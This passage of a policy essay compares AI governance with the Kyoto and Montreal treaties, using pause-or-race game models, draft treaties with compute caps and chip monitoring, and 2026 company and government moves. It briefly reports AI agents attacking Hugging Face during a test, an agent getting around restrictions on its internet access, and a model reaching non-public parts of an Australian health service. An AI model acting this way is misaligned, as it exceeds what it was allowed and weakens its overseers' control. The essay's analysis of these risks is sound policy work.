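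| Visibility of violations | Estimates from fuel use | Air samples | Few outward signs |
| Substitutes | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and shipping | Available within years | Narrower models, for some uses |
| Scientific agreement | Very strong by 2001 | Incomplete when talks began | Weak |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Months |

Fossil fuels give a country cheap energy whatever its neighbours do, and a country that free-rides on climate policy is not trying to defeat the countries that cut their emissions. Much of the gain from leading in AI, however, is relative, because a lead could bring military and economic power over those who fall behind. Perlo (2025) points out in *After Paris* that the dispute over China's status as a developing country in the climate talks never involved security fears as sharp as those about AI.

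Few actors can build advanced AI, which makes it more like CFCs than greenhouse gases. Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever dominate AI, although all three matter for the climate. Alberto goes further in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, arguing that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead everyone else. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

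A gap in points does not translate directly into a lead in months, and developers who are behind may catch up by learning the leader's methods. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew this lesson from the atomic bomb project. Soviet spies got around the secrecy at Los Alamos, and Ord expects that an AI laboratory with equally strict security would still have rivals close behind.

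Hatz also says that AI differs from nuclear technology in being digital and hard to detect. Air samples revealed new CFC-11 production, but they can't reveal a better training method. CFCs were also easier to replace than general-purpose AI, because a chemical company could switch to a product that did the same job. A hospital might likewise be content with a narrow AI system that only reads scans, but a government that wants to lead in every field would not.

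Experts also disagree far more about AI than about the climate. Perlo contrasts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S." Governments began the Kyoto talks before climate science was settled, so disagreement doesn't have to prevent a treaty, but it does make it harder for each side to know whether the other sees the danger.

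Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a limit on AI models took as long as Kyoto to enter into force, it might cover only models that are no longer in use.

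### A game of pausing and racing

Suppose two sides, either countries or companies, each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one side races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 10. In the last column of the table, each racer instead adds a separate risk, q.

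| This side | The other side | Payoff if p = 0.1 | Payoff if p = 0.3 | Payoff if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pauses | Races | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 | −4 |

When p is 0.1, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the climate model. Each side would race even if it were certain the other would hold back, so a treaty would need to penalize racing.

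When p is 0.3, each side prefers to pause if the other does. This preference switches at p = 0.2, where the expected loss of 10 × 0.2 equals the gain of 2 from racing. If the other side races, however, racing is still better by 2, because the catastrophe threatens both sides either way. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable at p = 0.3, much as in the experiments where students knew the threshold for catastrophe.

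When p is above 0.2, assurance therefore matters more than punishment. A side does better by pausing only if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is greater than 0.2/p, which is 67 per cent when p is 0.3 and 40 per cent when p is 0.5. Verification could provide that confidence, and neither side would want to break a pause that it could see the other keeping.

So far, a second racer has added no danger. If each racer adds its own risk q, and two racers together bring a risk of 2q, then joining a race gains 2 but costs another 10q. Above q = 0.2, pausing is best whatever the other side does. (If the two risks are independent, they partly overlap, and q has to exceed about 0.28.)

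CFCs resembled the game with a high q for the United States, since Sunstein's figures imply that the country would have gained from phasing them out even if no other country did. Greenhouse gases are closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Published models of AI races

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse almost the same game for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, the first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country facing one that accelerates has a probability x of being first, and any acceleration costs both countries c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

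(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 12, B is 4 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2, the same as the gain from racing in the game above. A shared loss of more than 2 turns the dilemma into a coordination problem.

The RAND model also has a version with repeated rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the countries have time to reward restraint and punish cheating, provided that restraint also leaves them better off in the meantime. If it could arrive at any moment, a country that cheats may win before the other can respond. Repeated rounds therefore help less with AI than with climate, where a country that discovers cheating still has decades to react.

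*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before both sides would prefer a joint pause. The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. Its author adds in a comment that if the loser's AI can cause one too, mutual pausing may be the only stable outcome, as in the game with q.

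People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if they are right, a race would risk war between great powers as well as loss of control of the AI, so states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

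Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In this model the race has already begun and the winner takes everything. Because a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, even the risk of a very large one deters neither side. The same effect appears in the game above, where racing is better by 2 at any value of p if the rival is racing. Tan's result therefore depends on assuming that the rival is racing. It explains why a race is hard to stop once it has started, but not why two sides that could check on each other would have to start one.

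Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe AI and making the winner share the prize. Sharing works well in the game. If a side that races alone must give the other side 2 of its 5 units, it keeps 3, the same as it could have had by pausing, and the other side no longer gains by joining the race.

The players in these games are equals, but real competitors are not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the winner takes everything, and that both sides are moderately uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. Their formulas then give the following results for two evenly matched states:

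- Both race if catastrophe is less than 0.76 times as bad as winning is good.
- Both pause, whatever the other does, if it is more than 2.16 times as bad.
- In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so.

If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races to catch up, and would join the pause only if catastrophe were at least 1.57 times as bad as winning is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise reports that players who fell behind were more likely to take risks.

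Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The formulas do not depend on this affiliation, but the claim that states may soon fear catastrophe enough to pause rests on open letters, opinion polls and government summits, which are much weaker evidence.

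### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The company had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma might act this way, and so might one that would pause if it trusted its rivals to pause too. But a company that thought its own racing carried a high q would have kept the pledge whatever its rivals did.

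OpenAI did pause some of its training without waiting for its rivals. During a test in July 2026, a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

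These pauses are what the game predicts when a developer fears its own model. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and pointed out that they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. He has a point, since some of the harm would fall on the company responsible. The pauses also count against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would not slow the race. But a leading company loses little by pausing for two weeks, so this does not show that OpenAI would give up its lead to avoid a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

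In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two steps require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's.

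The plan suits an assurance problem, because embedded evaluators could show each company whether the others were keeping their promises. It also commits Anthropic to less than the plan's title suggests, since Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training. Others had proposed a slowdown before him. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July, and *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown.

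Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, which Amodei thought some forms of coordination would require. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

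These replies are weak evidence of which game the companies think they are playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down, and would lose nothing by saying so. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, reviewing pledges led participants to pledge more but did not significantly raise their contributions. Letting evaluators in is better evidence than a statement of support, because they might find something embarrassing, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay.

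President Trump refused to slow down AI development. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he dismissed the warnings as being about "things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the game, this means he sees a low probability of disaster (p) and a large prize for winning. With those beliefs, he would want to race even if he were sure that China would pause, so verification alone would not change his mind. But he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies later that month.

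### Who gains from a pause?

In the game, both sides get 3 if they pause, but a pause that preserves the leader's advantage is worth less to everyone else. Suppose the laggard gets only 1 from a joint pause. It then gains 4 instead of 2 by racing alone, and it will keep to the pause only if p is above 0.4.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a race driven by commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's essay partly supports the critics, since he writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

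Chinese officials and media were suspicious too. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, and Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Soviet Union reacted similarly when the United States proposed in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study that Hatz reviews. China could fear losing control of AI as much as Amodei does and still refuse a pause that left it permanently behind.

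### Does the climate comparison mislead?

In Perlo's comparison, AI has fewer important players than climate, which should make agreement easier, but they are military rivals, which should make it harder. Kyoto's record could therefore make an AI agreement look either harder or easier to reach than it is. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, defends such comparisons because the differences can be instructive. For example, if a policy worked for nuclear weapons only because uranium is hard to obtain, anyone proposing it for AI has to find something equally scarce that AI depends on.

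Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states are wary of strict AI rules because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Kyoto faced a similar problem with leakage. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will always obstruct an agreement. Climate campaigners once assumed this, but China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Solar panels are profitable, however, so this example gives hope for AI mainly if safer models also sell better.

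A more basic objection is that the risk is too small to justify a pause. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and profits from selling AI chips, considers the risk overblown. Amodei himself thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a pause could delay treatments that would save many lives. In the game, both sides do better if both pause than if both race, even when p is zero, so it leaves out this objection. If mutual racing were instead worth 4 to each side, both would prefer it to a mutual pause as long as p was below 0.1.

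Surveys of experts cannot settle the matter. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. A 10 per cent risk is below the 20 per cent threshold in the original game, but that threshold assumes a catastrophe means a loss of 10. If the loss is 40, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk is enough for each side to want to pause if the other does.

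## How proposed AI agreements handle the problems Kyoto had

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit how powerful AI models become. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues provide a full text with commentary, and concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. Their draft avoids some of Kyoto's faults, but it depends on inspectors finding computer chips that a government may want to hide.

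### Which countries have to join first

Kyoto went ahead without the United States and set no limit for China. Scher and colleagues want the two countries to lead an AI agreement because most frontier AI development takes place there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but did nothing about other countries, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore aims for global participation and has no exempt group like Kyoto's developing countries.

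When a country outside a climate treaty burns more coal, it cancels part of what the treaty achieves. A country outside an AI treaty could cancel everything the treaty achieves by building a superintelligence nobody can control. Nearly all the countries able to build advanced AI therefore have to take part, although there are far fewer of these than countries that burn coal.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Their coalition would offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could sanction those that refused and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. Disrupting another country's project could start a conflict, so the threat is credible only if the coalition fears superintelligence more than conflict.

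Kyoto's history gives some reason to doubt Scher and colleagues' expectation that nearly every country will follow the United States and China. Developing countries refused limits in 1995 partly because rich countries had caused the problem, and India or Brazil could say the same about a race between American and Chinese companies. Developing countries would also have less say than under the Montreal Protocol, where they hold half the seats on the committee that runs its fund.

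Requiring both the United States and China to ratify the treaty before it takes effect would prevent a repeat of 2001, when Kyoto's other members carried on after the United States refused to ratify. But it would let either country hold out for a better offer, as Russia probably did over Kyoto.

### A cap on training compute

The draft limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban would therefore stop companies from training new models on the scale of these two, which anyone can already download and could keep using.

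This cap would be much stricter than Kyoto's limits. It would also create no surplus allowances, because it applies to each training run, and a country that trains no models would have nothing to sell. Trading would make little sense anyway, because one country's restraint does not make another country's dangerous model safer.

Other proposals would allow much larger models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap total training compute. One cap is 10²⁴ operations, one is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they prefer to err on the low side. If negotiators set the cap too high, it could require nothing of anyone, as Russia's Kyoto limit required nothing of Russia.

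A fixed cap on training compute also becomes weaker over time, because developers keep finding better training methods and data and so get more capable models from the same compute. Kyoto's caps didn't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm in one year as in the next. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 0.4 × 10²⁴ in two years and fit under a cap of 10²⁴. One that takes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, would fit in a little over four years.

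The draft addresses this problem in two ways. First, members could change the cap after the treaty took effect, as Montreal's members could with their limits, and keeping the council small would help them do so quickly. Second, the draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, including some work on better training methods. Inspectors would check compliance with the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This would be much harder than counting chips, because a few people can develop a new method without any unusual equipment.

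### What monitoring could detect

Kyoto's reviewers only checked emissions figures after governments had reported them, but under the draft AI agreement, inspectors would monitor AI chips while they were in use. Members would move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, anywhere else.

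Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, ask how well such a system would work as dangerous models came to need less compute. They think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because chipmaking, like CFC production, is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that inspectors could control a monitored facility, since they could cut its power as a last resort.

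Finding the chips that companies and governments already own is harder. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellite images can help find large sites, because these need distinctive cooling equipment. One program that recognises data centres in such images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts (about enough for 10,000 H100 chips), but missed all four smaller ones.

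How much a missed site matters depends on the cap. The table assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's top speed at low precision.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Visible from above? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
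| 100 | No distinctive sign | 4 months | 317 years |

Small hidden sites hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, because they would need decades to break it. Under a cap of 10²⁴, even a site with 100 chips could do so within months, which makes the stricter cap harder to verify. But the stricter cap also leaves a margin for error, because a small violation would not put a country far ahead at first. A site with 1,000 chips could break it in 12 days but would still need about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. This margin shrinks as training methods improve, and if members lower the cap in response, they have to look for even smaller sites.

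These estimates are uncertain in both directions. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But the finding about small sites rests on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies or whistleblowers might detect more. Their analysis also leaves out ordinary graphics cards, which might become powerful enough to matter.

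The paper does not cover how members should respond once they find a violation. Kyoto also had trouble with responding, since its committee did almost nothing when it saw that Canada might miss its limit.

### Access to chips, markets and AI services

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join by banning trade with outsiders and paying poorer members' costs. Scher and colleagues propose similar incentives for AI. Members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Because few companies make the chips, an outsider would have trouble finding another supplier. A member that left could also lose its access to AI services.

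The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

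These controls give China no reason to accept limits on AI, because the United States has not offered to lift them in return. Montreal's trade ban exempted countries that met the treaty's limits, even if they had not signed. The United States could similarly offer to sell China more chips for use in monitored data centres. It would then be supplying its main rival, so it would have to trust the monitoring.

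China can apply pressure too. It threatened unspecified countermeasures against the November rules, although on 24 November it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need. American leverage may also weaken as China develops its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, but he thought China's chip industry was probably many years behind.

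The European Union can instead restrict access to its market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on such models but does not ban them. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but like the EU's carbon charge on imports, it has much less effect on what a company makes for use elsewhere. The Act also exempts military systems.

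Paying countries for what they give up would be harder than under the Montreal Protocol, because nobody can calculate what a country loses by not building a more capable AI model. Giving members access to existing models would avoid that calculation. Access might satisfy a country that wants better hospitals, but probably not one that wants military superiority.

### How members could leave and how the limits could end

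Kyoto let members leave on a year's notice without giving a reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an AI agreement allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, but on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which China and the members of NATO have signed, and a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run as large as the agreement allows and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free of the limits before the data centre was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for one using a gigawatt of power allows twelve.

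The proposed notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. He notes that members could accept a longer period if they could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. By his reasoning, they would need a shorter one if construction became faster.

Finke chose the four-month withdrawal period with an outside threat in mind, but Canada left Kyoto to avoid the cost of staying. A member of an AI agreement that wanted to race could use the same clause, and it might not need to build anything because it would already have data centres full of monitored chips. A one-year period would give the other members more time to offer concessions or prepare sanctions, although Kyoto's made no difference in Canada's case because the other members had little to threaten it with. Requiring extraordinary circumstances for withdrawal would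 not help much, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite such a requirement.

Some researchers have proposed a stronger deterrent, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any member could halt another's AI development by withholding its key. This would be a large improvement on Kyoto's penalty, which depended on the offender giving up its own allowances, but it would also let one member blackmail the rest. Finke does not count on such keys being available, and expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

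An AI agreement also needs a way to end its limits. Kyoto's limits were supposed to become stricter, whereas most supporters of an AI limit want to lift it once developers can build more powerful models safely. Finke looked at treaties such as START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none contains a test for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation, created at the start, decides what developers must show before members raise the limit.

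Any test for when training can resume could be manipulated. Companies that wanted to resume would try to meet its wording whether or not their models were safe, while others might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed. A fixed end date would be easier to apply, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. What happens if members cannot agree on new terms is therefore important. Under Kyoto, countries without a new agreement had no limits after 2012. If an AI agreement's cap stayed in force instead, governments that wanted to relax it would have to persuade the others.

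### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The agreements that governments and companies have actually made are much weaker than these proposals.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Common limit on training | Checks | Cost of refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | None | Auditors working with each company | Bad publicity |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None | None announced | Loss of contact |
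| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | Scientific reports | None |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that volunteer | Each sets its own | Mostly the company's own reports | Bad publicity |

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check its safeguards, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other organisations' computer systems.

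The companies already tested their own models, so the outside auditors and board committees may be the most useful additions. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Kyoto's offset projects also relied on auditors that project developers chose, and those auditors approved many implausible claims. An AI company might choose a stricter auditor because a dangerous model could harm the company itself, but competitors under pressure to release models could agree on easy standards.

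### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American name but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked it.

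The AI incident channel planned by the US and China needs rules about what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyoto's members faced a similar task when they set up national systems for measuring emissions, and some took years to get them working. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

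A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, it is hard to know whether a person must choose each target or only approve the start of an operation. Neither side has described a way to check what the other's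 forces do. The agreement could still reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit how either country develops AI.

China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet in Shenzhen that week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had already suggested that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

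### The United Nations and self-set commitments

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the IPCC on climate change, the panel's 40 experts assess the evidence but do not tell governments what to do. A shared assessment could help governments decide whether they want a treaty. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. This position is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

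Governments could also copy the Paris Agreement, with each country choosing its own AI commitments and reporting on them. Companies tried something similar at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 of them promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, and no agreement penalized it, for example by cutting off its access to chips or customers.

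Letting countries set their own commitments would probably attract more of them than a cap would, and it could get governments used to reporting. It would not reassure a government that fears losing a race, because a rival could set itself a weak commitment or abandon a strong one. The Paris Agreement also gave countries five years between pledges, which would be far too long for AI.

### Objections to binding limits

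Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI systems, hurting companies and investors, and giving up the American lead. It could also last for decades, which would make any delay to medical advances much longer. They answer that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as accidents in the nuclear industry.

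The benefit of a pause depends on how much risk it removes. If the risk is 10 per cent now and would be 9 per cent after a ten-year pause, the pause removes one percentage point. If researchers learned how to control superintelligence in that time, the pause could remove nearly all of the risk. Supporters have to show that safety research would advance during a pause, even though researchers could not train more capable models to test their ideas on, and critics have to explain why developers would solve the problem in time without one.

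Another objection is that the agreement would give governments too much power. The United States and China would have great influence over who could use large numbers of chips, and inspectors would have access to the world's main data centres. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include switches for disabling chips. A government could use such controls against domestic opponents or foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the current race is riskier, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence first might gain more power than any inspector would have. Critics who doubt that superintelligence is close have less reason to accept the risk of abuse.

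Critics can also argue that honest countries would comply while others cheated. Employees or journalists might expose an American company that secretly trained a banned model, but their counterparts in China have less freedom to speak. Inspections could also reveal commercial or military secrets, as the United States argued when it rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings make this objection stronger for a low cap than for a high one. Members could start with a high cap and lower it as they learned to find smaller sites, but until then they would have to accept the risk from larger models.
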